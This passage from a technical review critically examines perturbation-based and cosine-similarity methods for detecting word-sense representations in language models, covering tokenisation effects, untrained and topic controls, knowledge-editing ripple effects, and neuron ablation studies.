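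Three wrong labels can lower a method's AUC even when the method makes no mistakes. Suppose a word has two senses with 50 sentences each, and a method ranks every true same-sense pair above every true different-sense pair. Now suppose three of the second sense's sentences are replaced by three additional sentences that use the first sense but are labelled as the second. Of the 1,225 pairs labelled as both belonging to the second sense, 141 now join different senses. Of the 2,500 pairs labelled as different, 150 share a sense. The AUC falls from 1 to about 0.94.

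The same errors shrink the differences between methods. If the mislabelled sentences are otherwise typical, each method's distance from 0.5 falls by about 12%, so a true lead of 0.10 appears as 0.088. Three errors in one word have almost no effect on the average over 20 words, but other words may have wrong labels that are harder to notice than those for "chair".

### The suffix "-er"

Rozner and Shain also compared the methods on the suffix "-er", whose two main uses are to turn verbs into nouns, as in "teacher", and to form comparatives, as in "taller". They trained the model to drop the suffix in one sentence, for example to replace "taller" with "tall" in "The man was taller than the boy". They then measured whether the model became more likely to drop "-er" in other sentences, and whether the change spread mainly to words with the same use of the suffix.

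On the full set of sentences, best-layer cosine wins in all five models. The picture changes when the words are separated by how the model's tokeniser treats them:

| Model | All: perturbation | All: best cosine | One token: perturbation | One token: best cosine | Split: perturbation | Split: best cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-base | 0.837 | 0.912 | 0.940 | 0.971 | 0.788 | 0.931 |
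| ModernBERT-large | 0.857 | 0.883 | 0.956 | 0.920 | 0.807 | 0.930 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.867 | 0.868 | 0.957 | 0.915 | 0.774 | 0.880 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.889 | 0.893 | 0.981 | 0.944 | 0.796 | 0.917 |
| GPT-BERT | 0.737 | 0.908 | 0.987 | 0.964 | 0.723 | 0.914 |

For words that are a single token, perturbation scores higher than cosine similarity in four of the five models. For words split into several tokens, it scores lower in all five, by between 0.106 and 0.191. Overall, the two methods are nearly tied in the two RoBERTa models. Perturbation scores higher overall than last-layer cosine similarity in every model, though in GPT-BERT only by 0.737 to 0.727.

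Perturbation is especially difficult with split words because the original and its replacement often differ in length. "Merrier" may take several tokens while "merry" takes one, so the two versions of the sentence don't line up during training. A masked model also gives no exact probability for a word of several tokens, so Rozner and Shain approximate it from the probabilities of the pieces. In RoBERTa-large, the average transfer between words with the same use of the suffix was 3.32 when both were single tokens and 0.95 when both were split and ended in different tokens.

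Rozner and Shain leave open whether the perturbation method works less well on split words or the model represents them less consistently. The cosine results favour the first explanation. Best-layer cosine separates the two uses of "-er" in split words with AUCs of 0.88 or more, so the model's vectors contain the distinction. The model may still rely on it less when a word is split.

Splitting also affects cosine, but differently. In ModernBERT-base, best-layer cosine scores 0.971 on single tokens and 0.931 on split words, but only 0.912 on the full set, which also includes pairs of one single-token word and one split word. Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel (2024), in *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content*, compared words from across the English vocabulary and found that these mixed pairs tend to have the lowest cosines, whatever the words mean, so including them disturbs the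 ranking. This should matter much less for word senses, because the two sentences in a pair share the same word and nearly always split it the same way.

Besides tokenisation, the suffix and word-sense experiments differ in how much information the word itself provides. "Taller" is a comparative in every sentence, so a model given the word can classify it with little context, whereas only context can distinguish the senses of "square". Giving the model the word therefore gives cosine a much larger advantage in the suffix test.

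Perturbation also has access to the words themselves, because it trains the model to output them. When Rozner and Shain removed the sentence around the word in RoBERTa-large, the AUC rose slightly for single-token words, from 0.981 to 0.995, but fell from 0.796 to 0.681 for words split into several tokens. In another variant, they trained the model only towards "blue" in place of the "-er" word, so the training target gave no information about the suffix. The overall AUC fell from 0.889 to 0.743. Much of the success with "-er" therefore depends on the words themselves. In the word-sense test, every sentence for "square" has the same two outputs, "glam" and "square", so the outputs can't help distinguish the senses. Good results on the suffix are therefore weak evidence that perturbation will detect distinctions that depend on context alone.

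### Do split words explain GPT-BERT's score?

GPT-BERT's tokeniser always splits five of the 20 words ("crane", "hood", "java", "mole" and "pitcher") into two tokens. ModernBERT always splits only "crane". RoBERTa can split a target word when it comes first in the sentence, but this happens in only five of the test sentences. Perturbation performs poorly on split words in the suffix test, so they could explain its low score of 0.692 in GPT-BERT.

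The five split words can't explain all of GPT-BERT's gap. If perturbation did no better than chance on them, the other 15 words would need an average AUC of 0.756 to give 0.692 overall, still well below the 0.811 of RoBERTa-base, the next lowest model. For the 15 words to reach 0.811, the split words would have to average about 0.34, far worse than chance. GPT-BERT is also the weakest model by both cosine scores. The most likely reason for most of the gap is that a model trained on so little text distinguishes the senses less well.

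Split words could more easily explain why perturbation scores 0.021 below best-layer cosine in this model. An extra 0.084 on each of the five split nouns would close the gap. In the suffix test, GPT-BERT's perturbation score was 0.264 lower for split words than for single tokens, while its best-layer cosine score was only 0.050 lower, a difference of 0.214. If splitting lowered perturbation's score on the five nouns by the same extra 0.214, correcting for it would raise perturbation's average by about 0.054 to 0.746, above best-layer cosine's 0.713. This estimate is rough because "mole" always splits into the same two pieces, whereas the suffix test compares words that split in different ways.

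The calculation also assumes that splitting a word barely reduces cosine's accuracy when the same word appears in both sentences. Results from Garí Soler and colleagues seem to contradict this. They used the cosine between two uses of a word to judge whether its meaning was the same, on sets with equal numbers of same-meaning and different-meaning pairs (only roughly equal for whole words). With BERT, accuracy was 70% for whole words but 57% for pairs in which the word was split both times. CharacterBERT, which reads words letter by letter and never splits them, scored 67% and 66% on the same two groups.

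But their classifier learned its cut-off from whole words, and split words tend to have higher cosines. It therefore classified too many split pairs as having the same meaning, and in the full set it identified only 18 of the 97 pairs with different meanings. An AUC calculated separately for each word does not depend on a cut-off, so cosine's loss on GPT-BERT's five nouns could be much smaller.

Garí Soler and colleagues also found that similarity scores for split and whole words usually peak at different layers. Best-layer cosine can adapt to this because it picks a layer for each word. Perturbation uses one learning rate and one number of steps for all 20 words, so a setting that suits "square" may suit "mole" poorly. Rozner and Shain tuned these settings to give the best average, and 15 of the 20 words are single tokens in GPT-BERT. The tuned settings vary widely between tasks. For GPT-BERT,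 they chose five steps at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ for the suffix and one step at 10⁻⁶ for word senses.

Averaging GPT-BERT's scores over the 15 unsplit words, for all three measures, would answer most of this without new training. "Crane" offers a second check, since ModernBERT splits it and RoBERTa normally doesn't. If splitting is the problem, perturbation should do worse on "crane", relative to other words, in ModernBERT than in RoBERTa.

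## Whether transfer shows word senses or something else

A high AUC under perturbation means that a change learned in one sentence spreads mainly to sentences with the same labelled sense. Rozner and Shain conclude that the models represent word senses, but this follows only if nothing else would make the change spread in the same way. Their main check for other causes is to repeat the test on models with random weights.

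### What the untrained control rules out

The untrained models have the same architecture and tokeniser as the trained ones but have learned nothing. These are their AUCs under perturbation:

| Model | Word senses, untrained | Suffix "-er", untrained |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-base | 0.556 | 0.529 |
| ModernBERT-large | 0.553 | 0.537 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.502 | 0.514 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.515 | 0.518 |
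| GPT-BERT | 0.563 | 0.537 |

The trained models score between 0.69 and 0.89 on the same two tests, so most of what perturbation detects comes from training. Rozner and Shain point out that some methods that learn from labelled examples find their target distinction even in random networks, so perturbation's low scores on random networks are an advantage.

A score near 0.5 doesn't mean that nothing transfers. In the suffix experiment, Rozner and Shain compared pairs of words that share a final token, such as "er", with pairs that don't. These are the average transfers in RoBERTa-large:

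| Pair | Same use, untrained | Different use, untrained | Same use, trained | Different use, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared final token | 2.6 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.04 |
| No shared final token | −0.12 | −0.08 | 1.87 | −0.01 |

The untrained model transfers the change strongly between words that share a token, even if they use the suffix differently. This is probably because fine-tuning alters the shared token's output vector, and a random network responds to that in almost any context. In the trained model, sharing a token adds almost no transfer between a noun such as "teacher" and a comparative such as "taller".

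In the word-sense test, nearly all the sentences for a word share their output tokens, because each one replaces the same word with "glam". An untrained model therefore probably transfers the change to all of them about equally, whatever the sense, which is why its AUC is near 0.5.

Tokenization may also explain why ModernBERT and GPT-BERT score slightly above 0.5. A word that opens a sentence often has a different token from the same word later on, because the later token includes the space before it. Rozner and Shain attribute cross-shaped patterns in the untrained grids to these token differences. If Apple the company opens more sentences than the fruit does, the AUC would rise a little without any learning.

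Rozner and Shain show the cosine scores for untrained models as grids but report no AUC for them, so the control doesn't establish that perturbation is better than cosine similarity in this respect. If cosine similarity also had an AUC of about 0.5 in untrained models, both methods would pass the control.

### Topic as a rival explanation

An untrained model has learned neither the senses of "apple" nor that "software" and "laptop" belong to the same topic. Using it as a control can therefore rule out explanations that require no learning, such as shared tokens, but not explanations based on other things the trained model learned, such as topic.

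The most plausible of these is topic. Every training sentence for "apple" involves the same change, and the mask hides the word, so the sentences differ only in their contexts. Suppose the model learns to put "glam" in "___ released a new laptop". It might have learned to use "glam" for the company or in texts about technology. Either would transfer to "the software runs only on ___ computers" and not to "she baked an ___ pie", so the AUC can't distinguish them.

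A very simple model shows that topic alone could produce a high AUC. One version of word2vec predicts a missing word from the average of the fixed vectors of the words around it. It ignores word order and has a single output vector for "apple", so it does not represent the company and the fruit separately. Perturbation could still be applied to it. Its final state h is the average of the context vectors, so the output vectors contribute 2r h(E) · h(T) to transfer, as they do in larger models. Suppose r is 0.1 and h is (2, 0) for the laptop sentence, (1.5, 0.5) for the software sentence and (0.5, 2) for the pie sentence. Training on the laptop sentence then contributes 0.6 to the software sentence and 0.2 to the pie sentence. If the two topics differ this much in vocabulary throughout the dataset, the AUC will be high.

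An average that separates company contexts from fruit contexts does not necessarily represent the two senses of "apple", because it would also separate sentences about Microsoft from sentences about bananas. It describes the text around the gap and has no particular connection to the word itself.

In CoarseWSD-20, topic is a strong clue to a word's sense. Loureiro and colleagues also trained FastText without pretrained vectors, so it learned about each word only from the labelled sentences. It still chose the right sense 90.0% of the time on average, and 96.5% for "apple". The advantage of contextual embeddings is also smaller when the training data are balanced. With equal numbers of training sentences for each sense, BERT-Large scores 95.9 and FastText with pretrained vectors scores 89.5 when rare and common senses count equally. This gap of 6.4 points, compared with 11.5 for the original,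 unbalanced data, is the more relevant one because Rozner and Shain also balanced their sample.

There is also evidence that trained models group contexts in ways that don't match senses. Loureiro and colleagues found that BERT places mentions of spring in a particular year, such as "spring 2005", apart from other mentions of the season. When given very few examples, their BERT-based systems tended to choose the number sense of "square" if any number appeared nearby, as in "it has 4 trapezoid and 2 square faces". *Contextualized language models for semantic change detection* (Kutuzov, Velldal and Øvrelid, 2022) used contextual embeddings to look for English words that had changed meaning over five decades. The method often gave high change scores to words that had acquired no new sense, because their contexts had changed.

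### How far the context alone can go

Liu, McCarthy and Korhonen (2021), in *Measuring Context-Word Biases in Lexical Semantic Datasets*, measured how much models need to see the word at all. They trained BERT on tests of word meaning in the usual way, then trained it again with the word masked. They also trained a version with the whole input masked, which could learn only how common each answer was. Their measure of context bias is

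context bias = (score with word masked − score with everything masked) / (full score − score with everything masked)

A context bias of 1 means that seeing the word adds nothing. BERT's context bias was high, and in some cases close to 1, for standard word sense disambiguation and for most tests that ask whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

People depended more on the target word than BERT did. On one cross-lingual test, people scored 87.9% with the full sentences and 69% with the word masked. Chance is 50%, so their context bias, the share of above-chance accuracy that remained after masking the word, was 19/37.9, or 0.50. BERT scored 71% and 66%, which gives a context bias of about 0.76 if its score with everything masked was also 50%.

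The correct answer can depend on the word being compared, as one of Liu and colleagues' examples shows. "Breed" has different meanings in "Google represents a new breed of entrepreneurs" and "The breed of tulip", so the correct answer is "different". With the word masked, one person guessed "type" and answered that the meaning was the same, which is right for "type". BERT answered "different" whether the word was "breed", "type" or masked. Liu and colleagues found 11 cases in which a person's guess changed the correct answer, and BERT kept its original answer in seven of them.

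Perturbation always masks the word, so it tests just the context-only condition. The state at the mask could encode the topic, or the kind of word that would fit the gap (a company name in one sentence, a food in another). The kind of word is closer to a sense of "apple" than the topic is. But the model would compute the same state if the missing word were "microsoft" and the context didn't reveal that.

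### Evidence from the suffix ablations

Rozner and Shain did not test the topic explanation directly, but their variants of the suffix experiment bear on it. These are the AUCs for RoBERTa-large:

| Training | All words | Single token | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise "tall", lower "taller" (the standard method) | 0.889 | 0.981 | 0.796 |
| Raise "tall" only | 0.831 | 0.963 | 0.755 |
| Standard method, without the sentence | 0.792 | 0.995 | 0.681 |
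| Raise "blue", lower "taller" | 0.767 | 0.836 | 0.738 |
| Raise "blue" only | 0.743 | 0.782 | 0.717 |
| Raise "talleze", lower "taller" | 0.709 | 0.794 | 0.665 |

The most relevant score is 0.743, from training that only raises the probability of "blue", because the training sentences then differ only in their contexts. Training the model to put "blue" in "The man was ___ than the boy" still affects sentences with comparatives more than sentences with nouns such as "teacher". A score well above chance can therefore come largely from similarity between contexts.

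Some of the other clues remain. Raising the probability of "blue" also lowers the probabilities of the words the model had expected in the gap, which will include other comparatives, such as "shorter". Rozner and Shain measure the odds of "blue" against the "-er" word in each test sentence, so these lower probabilities can contribute to transfer.

The ablation shows that perturbation can separate two classes using context, which is the only thing that differs between the sentences for one word. It doesn't show that topic produces the word-sense scores, because the contexts for the suffix differ mostly in grammar, while those for most words in CoarseWSD-20 differ mostly in topic. With the suffix, one kind of gap needs a comparative and the other needs a noun.

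### Tests that would separate sense from topic

The most direct test would vary sense and topic independently. "Crane" is a good word for this test because the bird and the machine are both common nouns, whereas the senses of "apple" also differ in grammar, since the company's name is a proper noun.

| Sentence | Sense | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| The crane lifted a steel beam onto the tower | machine | construction |
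| The crane lowered a rescued dolphin into the bay | machine | wildlife |
| The crane waded through the marsh to find frogs | bird | wildlife |
| The crane built its nest on the scaffolding | bird | construction |

Suppose transfer is 1 between sentences that share whatever the model responds to, and 0 otherwise. If the model responds only to sense, the AUC for sense is 1. If it responds only to topic, the AUC is 0.25, because same-sense pairs never share a topic here, while half of the different-sense pairs do. If instead a shared sense and a shared topic each add 1 to transfer, the AUC is 0.75. In CoarseWSD-20, where sense and topic largely coincide, all three models could score close to 1.

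Minimal pairs, sentences that differ in as few words as possible, offer a larger ready-made test. *RAW-C* (Trott and Bergen, 2021) contains four sentences for each of 112 ambiguous words, two per meaning. For "bat", they are "He saw a fruit bat", "He saw a furry bat", "He saw a wooden bat" and "He saw a baseball bat". The sentences for a word usually differ in only one word, so a general similarity in vocabulary can't produce the transfer. "Fruit" and "furry" are also barely related, except that both can describe the animal.

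The dataset includes human ratings, from 0 to 4, of how related the two uses are. The median rating was 4 for the same meaning, 2 for different but related meanings and 0 for unrelated ones. Trott and Bergen found that cosines from BERT and an older model, ELMo, separated same-meaning from different-meaning pairs but did not reliably distinguish related meanings from unrelated ones. If transfer could distinguish related from unrelated meanings, it would match human judgements where those cosines did not.

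Masking is a problem for this test. "He saw a furry ___" provides little evidence that the missing word is "bat", so the model's state may represent only some furry animal. Transfer to "He saw a fruit ___" might then be weak even in a model that distinguishes the two meanings of "bat" whenever the word is present.

Another approach is to keep the context and change the word. *AM2iCo* (2021), a cross-lingual test of word meaning, does this to penalise models that ignore the word. About a quarter of its examples take a sentence pair with matching meanings and switch the target to a related word in the same context. For perturbation, one could train the model to predict "glam" in place of "apple" in a sentence about the company, then check whether "glam" also becomes more likely in sentences where the missing word was "microsoft". If it rises as much there as in other sentences about Apple,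 transfer depends on the kind of word that fits the gap, not on a sense of "apple".

A bag-of-words baseline would require no new sentences. It would average the fixed vectors of the context words in each of Rozner and Shain's 1,606 sentences, leaving out the target word, and compute the cosine between the averages for each pair of sentences. The AUC of these cosines would show how well topic alone separates the senses on the scale Rozner and Shain use. FastText's accuracy can't show this, because FastText was trained on labelled examples.

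A high baseline would show that topic alone could produce the result, but not that the model relies on it. A better test would compare same-sense and different-sense pairs with equal bag-of-words similarity. If transfer were still higher for the same-sense pairs, topic as measured by bag-of-words similarity could not explain the difference.

The results for individual words may already provide some evidence. The three senses of "bass" (the guitar, the singing voice and the double bass) all come from texts about music, so a high AUC for "bass" would be harder to explain by topic than a high AUC for "apple". But vocabulary still helps with "bass". FastText with pretrained vectors scores 81.3 on it when the senses count equally, close to BERT-Large's 84.0.

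### An earlier version of the method and its critics

Psychologists have found that people who read many sentences with the same structure come to expect more of them, an effect called priming. Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen (2019), in *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations*, applied this idea to language models. They fine-tuned each of 75 trained LSTMs, an older type of autoregressive model, on 20 sentences of one type. They then measured the drop in surprisal (the negative log probability of the words) on 50 new sentences of either the same type or a different one. A larger drop meant that the model represented the two types more similarly.

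Five of the seven sentence types contained relative clauses, as in "The conspiracy that the employee welcomed divided the beautiful country", and the other two used similar words but joined two verbs with "and". The training and test sentences shared function words and some modifiers but no other content words. Prasad and colleagues also corrected for surprisal falling further in sentences that were more surprising to begin with.

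For all seven types, surprisal fell more on new sentences of the same type than on sentences of other types. Fine-tuning on one kind of relative clause also helped more with other kinds of relative clause than with the sentences joined by "and". Prasad and colleagues concluded that the models tracked abstract properties of sentences.

Prasad and colleagues included an untrained control, and it gave a less favourable result than Rozner and Shain's. Like the trained models, the untrained ones showed more transfer within each class of sentences than between classes. The trained models separated a class better than the untrained ones when its sentences shared function words such as "that" or "by", but they did no better on the class of all relative clauses, which share no function word. Prasad and colleagues suspect that even the untrained models could separate this class because the other sentences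 all contained "and".

Kodner and Gupta (2020), in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, then ran the test on models that had learned from text but could not be using sentence structure. One, an n-gram model that predicts a word from at most the three words before it, showed a larger effect for the same type than for other types in six of the seven cases. They also fine-tuned the original LSTMs on sentences with the words in random order and tested them on normal sentences. Again, six of the seven types showed the effect.

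The effects were smaller than in the original study, and neither baseline reproduced all of that study's results. When Kodner and Gupta compared all relative clauses with the sentences joined by "and", the n-gram model showed the expected pattern only after fine-tuning on the "and" sentences, and the LSTMs with scrambled input showed it only after fine-tuning on relative clauses. Kodner and Gupta suggest that word order and vocabulary together produced the larger effect in the original study.

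For word senses, the equivalent of the n-gram model would be a model that has learned which words occur together but does not represent separate senses, such as the version of word2vec that averages context vectors. Rozner and Shain do not include such a control. Their untrained models lack senses, but they also lack everything else a model learns in training, including which words occur together.

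Kodner and Gupta also objected that Prasad and colleagues never defined how large an effect had to be, so even a very small difference counted as success. The AUC partly answers this because it has a fixed chance level and a maximum. But the test still lacks a baseline showing what AUC a trained model without senses would reach.

Another objection was that sentences built from templates contain unnatural regularities that a model can exploit. CoarseWSD-20 avoids this because its sentences come from Wikipedia. But templates also let Prasad and colleagues match vocabulary across sentence types, and the vocabulary of the Wikipedia sentences isn't matched in this way.

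Rozner and Shain dealt with these objections best in an experiment on syntax. In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked", which leaves a gap after the verb. They trained Pythia-1.4B, an autoregressive model, to put "him" after "liked" instead of the full stop. They then tested whether similar errors became more likely in other constructions with a gap. They used different output words in training and testing, and paired each test sentence with a nearly identical one that had no gap.

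Training the model on ordinary text raised transfer between constructions with a gap by 1.55, compared with the untrained model, but it also raised transfer to the partner sentences without a gap by 0.65. About 42% of the increase was therefore unrelated to gaps, and an untrained control alone would not have revealed this. Early in training, after 512 steps, the model transferred the change about equally to sentences with and without a gap. Someone who compared only that version with the untrained one could have wrongly concluded that it already represented gaps.

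The word-sense experiment has no equivalent of these partner sentences. An equivalent would have to match the training sentence in topic but use the word in another sense, as two of the "crane" sentences do.

Perturbation is new in that it needs only one training example, replaces one chosen word, and works on word senses in models that read text in both directions. Rozner and Shain write that, to their knowledge, it is also the first method to define representation by its effect on learning. This claim is too broad, because Prasad and colleagues also fine-tuned trained models and used the spread of what the models learned to measure how similar representations were. Rozner and Shain cite neither Prasad and colleagues' paper nor Kodner and Gupta's.

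### Learning a change and using a sense

If better controls ruled out topic as the explanation, transfer would show that the model's weights are arranged so that a change learned for one sense stays mostly within that sense. This is a causal result, since Rozner and Shain change the weights and observe the effect. But the criterion for causal use requires changing the sense distinction itself while the weights stay fixed, and perturbation never does that.

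Rozner and Shain regard representations as conduits for learning, so they take the spread of a change as evidence in itself of a representation. This argument has some force because the single training sentence has no sense label. The model can't learn from that sentence which others share its sense, so the pattern of transfer must depend on how the model already processes them. But it may process them differently without using the difference in its predictions. The earlier toy model used only tense, yet it still transferred changes according to sense, because fine-tuning made it start using a distinction that previously had no effect.

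Prasad and colleagues tested whether transfer was linked to ordinary behaviour. Their models often failed to choose "swims" over "swim" in sentences such as "The farmer that the parents love swims". The researchers expected models to do better if they treated this kind of relative clause as similar to the others, because they could then apply what they had learned from easier sentences, but found no significant correlation. The similarity may have been too weak to help, or the models may not have used it for this task.

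Transfer directly shows how new training will generalise, which is a separate question from whether the model represents word senses. If a developer wanted a model to call the company Apple by another name, high transfer within each sense and low transfer between them would suggest that the model would still call the fruit an apple after training. That prediction would hold whether the model separated the sentences by sense or by topic, as long as sense and topic coincided in the texts it later processed.

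### When a change fails to spread

Rozner and Shain suggest that weak transfer can help show when a representation has not yet emerged in training. Research on knowledge editing, which changes a model's weights to update a fact, gives a reason for caution. If an edit changes a person's employer, for example, the answers to questions about that person's colleagues should change too, which researchers call a ripple effect.

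*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced a benchmark that tests whether editing one fact also updates related facts, and found that well-known editing methods often failed to do this consistently. A simple method that put the new fact in the prompt and left the weights unchanged did best. A model can therefore connect two facts when one is in its prompt, even if editing its weights to change one doesn't update the other. When that happens, the missing transfer doesn't mean the model lacks the connection.

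*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) finds that the cosine similarity between the gradients of related facts predicts how well an edit spreads between them, with a correlation of up to 0.85. This fits the formula for transfer. Edits tend not to spread when the gradients have low similarity, even if the facts are closely related in meaning. Two sentences with the same sense of "square" could likewise depend on different weights, and perturbation would then show little transfer between them.

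Changes can also spread where they shouldn't. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) compared five editing methods and found more unwanted changes when the facts meant to stay the same were close to the edited fact inside the model. Facts that should change updated better when they were closer to the edited fact, but only up to a point, and very close facts sometimes updated less well if their correct new answers differed. These results are correlations, and facts may behave differently from word senses.

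Editing through the prompt has worked, which suggests a way to check a low perturbation score. One could place "They met in the glam at noon" before each test sentence, instead of fine-tuning on it, and measure how much the odds of "glam" against "square" rise. If they rose mainly in other sentences about town squares, while fine-tuning produced no such pattern, the low score would reflect how the model learns rather than a failure to tell those contexts from others.

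## Tests that change a model's activations instead of its weights

Researchers can test whether a model causally uses a sense distinction by changing its activations, the values it computes while processing a sentence. Perturbation can't test this directly because it changes the model's weights. The main ways to change activations are ablation, patching and steering.

### Changing the sense of "square"

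Two models could fill the blank in "They met in the square, next to the ___" using the earlier toy vectors for "square". The first number in each vector is 3 for the shape and −3 for the town space, and the second depends on tense. In one model, the log odds of "triangle" against "fountain" in the blank equal the first number. The other model uses only the tense, so its log odds for these two words are always 0.

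| Intervention | Vector for "square" | Log odds, model using sense | Log odds, model using tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−3, 1) | −3 | 0 |
| Ablation: set the first number to its average | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Patching: copy the first number from a shape sentence | (3, 1) | 3 | 0 |
| Steering: add 2 to the first number | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 |

In the model that uses the sense, ablation makes the two words equally likely, patching reverses the preference, and steering weakens it from about 20:1 to about 3:1. The weights, the sentence and the second number stay the same throughout.

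Changing activations tests whether a model uses a sense during inference more directly than fine-tuning does, because the effects depend only on connections the model already has. Changing the sense has no effect in the model that uses tense instead, whereas a fine-tuning step could make that model start using the sense. Choosing what to change is hard because a real vector has hundreds of numbers, with no labels showing which ones represent the sense.

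The effect of ablation also depends on which sentences are used to compute the average. If nine in ten are about town squares, the average is −2.4. Ablation then barely changes a sentence about a town square, but it moves a sentence about the shape from 3 to −2.4, almost as far as patching would. Effects on a common and a rare sense are comparable only if the average gives both senses equal weight.

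### Removing sense-selective neurons

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, ablated individual neurons, each of which contributes one number to a layer's computation. They took 407 nouns and verbs from SemCor, each with two clearly different senses and at least five sentences per sense (about ten on average). For each word and neuron, they divided the difference between the neuron's average activations for the two senses by the spread of its activations within each sense. They called a neuron sense-selective if it scored above 2, and sense-blind if it was active but scored below 0.5. In GPT-2, fewer than 1% of neurons were sense-selective at any layer.

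They then replaced the selected neurons' activations with their dataset averages, at the position of the ambiguous word and in all layers at once. As controls, they ablated equal numbers of sense-blind and random neurons, matched layer by layer. The outcome was the change in perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text, on sentences with each sense. These are the results for 53 words in GPT-2, with 142 neurons in each group:

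| Ablated neurons | Change on sense A sentences | Change on sense B sentences | Difference between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 | 0.66 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 | 2.52 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 | 0.32 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 | 0.24 |

Ait Hou and Hwa report that ablating selective neurons is 6.6 times as specific to one sense as ablating blind ones. That figure is the average of 0.66 and 2.52, divided by 0.24. Compared with random neurons, the ratio is about 5. The average also hides a large difference between the two senses. For sense A, the effect of 0.55 is smaller than the 0.64 change from removing random neurons, though in the opposite direction. The result for sense B is much more convincing, since the effect of 2.62 is four times the largest random change.

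Another of their measures is closer to the definition of causal use. For "bank", they compared the probabilities GPT-2 assigned to words such as "loan" and "account" with those it assigned to "river" and "shore". Across all the words tested, GPT-2 assigned higher probabilities to the words related to the correct sense 73% of the time. Ablating selective neurons lowered this by 8 percentage points, and ablating blind neurons lowered it by less than 1. If chance is 50%, the selective neurons account for about a third of the model's above-chance accuracy.

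The accuracy test used held-out sentences, which matters because some neurons will look selective by chance. With five sentences per sense and normally distributed activations, about 1.3% of neurons would score above 2 even if none responded to sense, a larger share than Ait Hou and Hwa found. With ten sentences per sense, about 0.03% would.

Much of the sense information probably survives the ablation. Ait Hou and Hwa also trained classifiers on CoarseWSD-20, and in GPT-2 the most selective quarter of neurons gave 89.8% accuracy while the blind neurons still gave 83.6%. Neurons that each respond almost equally to both senses can apparently identify the sense when combined. (In a separate test on SemCor words, a classifier using blind neurons did no better than chance, perhaps because it had far fewer sentences to learn from.)

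The effect is weaker in larger models. In models of up to 345 million parameters, ablating selective neurons changed the model's predictions three to five times as much as ablating the controls, measured by KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. In models with 12 or 13 billion parameters, it changed them 1.2 to 2.1 times as much. Larger models may spread a sense over more neurons, or the ablated neurons may be too small a share of the network.

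Topic is a possible confound here too. A neuron that responds to financial text will look selective for the financial sense of "bank", and removing it will make financial text harder to predict. One could check whether the same neurons also separate the two sets of sentences at an unambiguous word such as "the". If they do, they probably respond to topic.

### Boosting one component of a word

Choosing what to change would be easier if a model stored each word as separate components. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, built such a model. A Backpack gives each word several fixed vectors, usually 16, which they call sense vectors. A Transformer, the standard language-model architecture, reads the text and decides how much weight each vector gets:

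state at position i = Σⱼ Σₖ αₖᵢⱼ · C(wordⱼ)ₖ

Here C(wordⱼ)ₖ is the k-th vector of the word at position j, and α is its weight. The next-token scores are a linear function of this state, so a sense vector changes these scores in the same direction in every sentence, by an amount that depends on α.

Hewitt and colleagues noticed that the tenth sense vector of words such as "nurse" and "CEO" carried gender stereotypes. In prompts such as "My CEO said that", the model's preferred pronoun, "he" or "she", was on average 4.34 times as probable as the other. Removing the tenth vector lowered the ratio to 2.88. Hewitt and colleagues say that their sense vectors do not correspond to word senses in the usual meaning. For example, one vector for "science" is associated with "fiction" and another with "settled".

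A Backpack also has to be trained as one from the start. When Cruz and Aji (2026), in *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces*, converted an ordinary model, SmolLM2-360M, into a Backpack, its perplexity rose from 25 to between 196 and 357. They therefore kept the original model frozen and trained a second pathway beside it:

new final state = original final state + g × sense mixture

The gate g starts at zero, so the combined model initially behaves exactly like the original. After training, its perplexity was still 25.

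To test the components, Cruz and Aji used CoInCo, a dataset in which people suggested substitutes for words in sentences. For "article" in "The reporter filed the article before noon", the suggestions included "story", "piece" and "report". The model read a prompt asking for a suitable substitute, and the researchers multiplied one component of the target word by 1.2. They measured the change in the log of the total probability of the human substitutes, weighted by how many people had suggested each one. These are the averages over 5,161 cases:

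| How the component was chosen | Change in log probability | Cases with an increase |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the human substitutes | +0.00164 | 100% |
| Best for the model's own top predictions | +0.00111 | 89.8% |
| Largest contribution | +0.000005 | 49.6% |
| Random | −0.000008 | 50.6% |
| Largest vector | −0.000037 | 48.4% |

The effects are tiny, since an increase of 0.00164 would raise a probability of 10% to only about 10.02%. Cruz and Aji deliberately kept the boost small to avoid disturbing other predictions.

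The 100% success rate is not evidence that the components encode senses. A random component raises the substitutes' probability about half the time, so the best of 32 will almost always raise it. The 89.8% is more informative because the component was chosen without using the human answers. But a component that raises the model's own top predictions will also tend to raise the human substitutes if the two lists overlap. A better control would choose the best component for equally probable words that fit another sense of the target. If those words rose just as easily, the components would be able to raise words in general, not just those that fit the right sense.

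Cruz and Aji also argue that their sense components steer more precisely than individual numbers in the model's ordinary hidden states. Editing the best of these numbers shifted the substitutes 6.2 times as far as editing the sense component, but with 31 times the KL divergence. This comparison is misleading because, for small edits, KL divergence grows with the square of the shift. Making the hidden-state edit 6.2 times weaker would divide its KL divergence by about 39, leaving it slightly below that of the sense component, so the two are about equally precise at equal strength.

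The experiment also can't show whether SmolLM2 itself uses word senses, because the components belong to a pathway that Cruz and Aji added. The boost changes only the final state, which is converted directly into output scores, so none of the original layers processes the change. The experiment does show that someone can add adjustable components to an existing model without harming its predictions.

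### Attention heads, sparse autoencoders and layers

A model can identify the sense of an ambiguous word only if its attention heads copy information from the context to that word's position. Rivière and Trott looked for heads that attend from the ambiguous word back to the clue, for example from "lamb" to "marinated". In Pythia-14M, two heads in layer 3 stood out, and their attention to the clue increased at about the same point in training as the model's cosines began to match human judgements.

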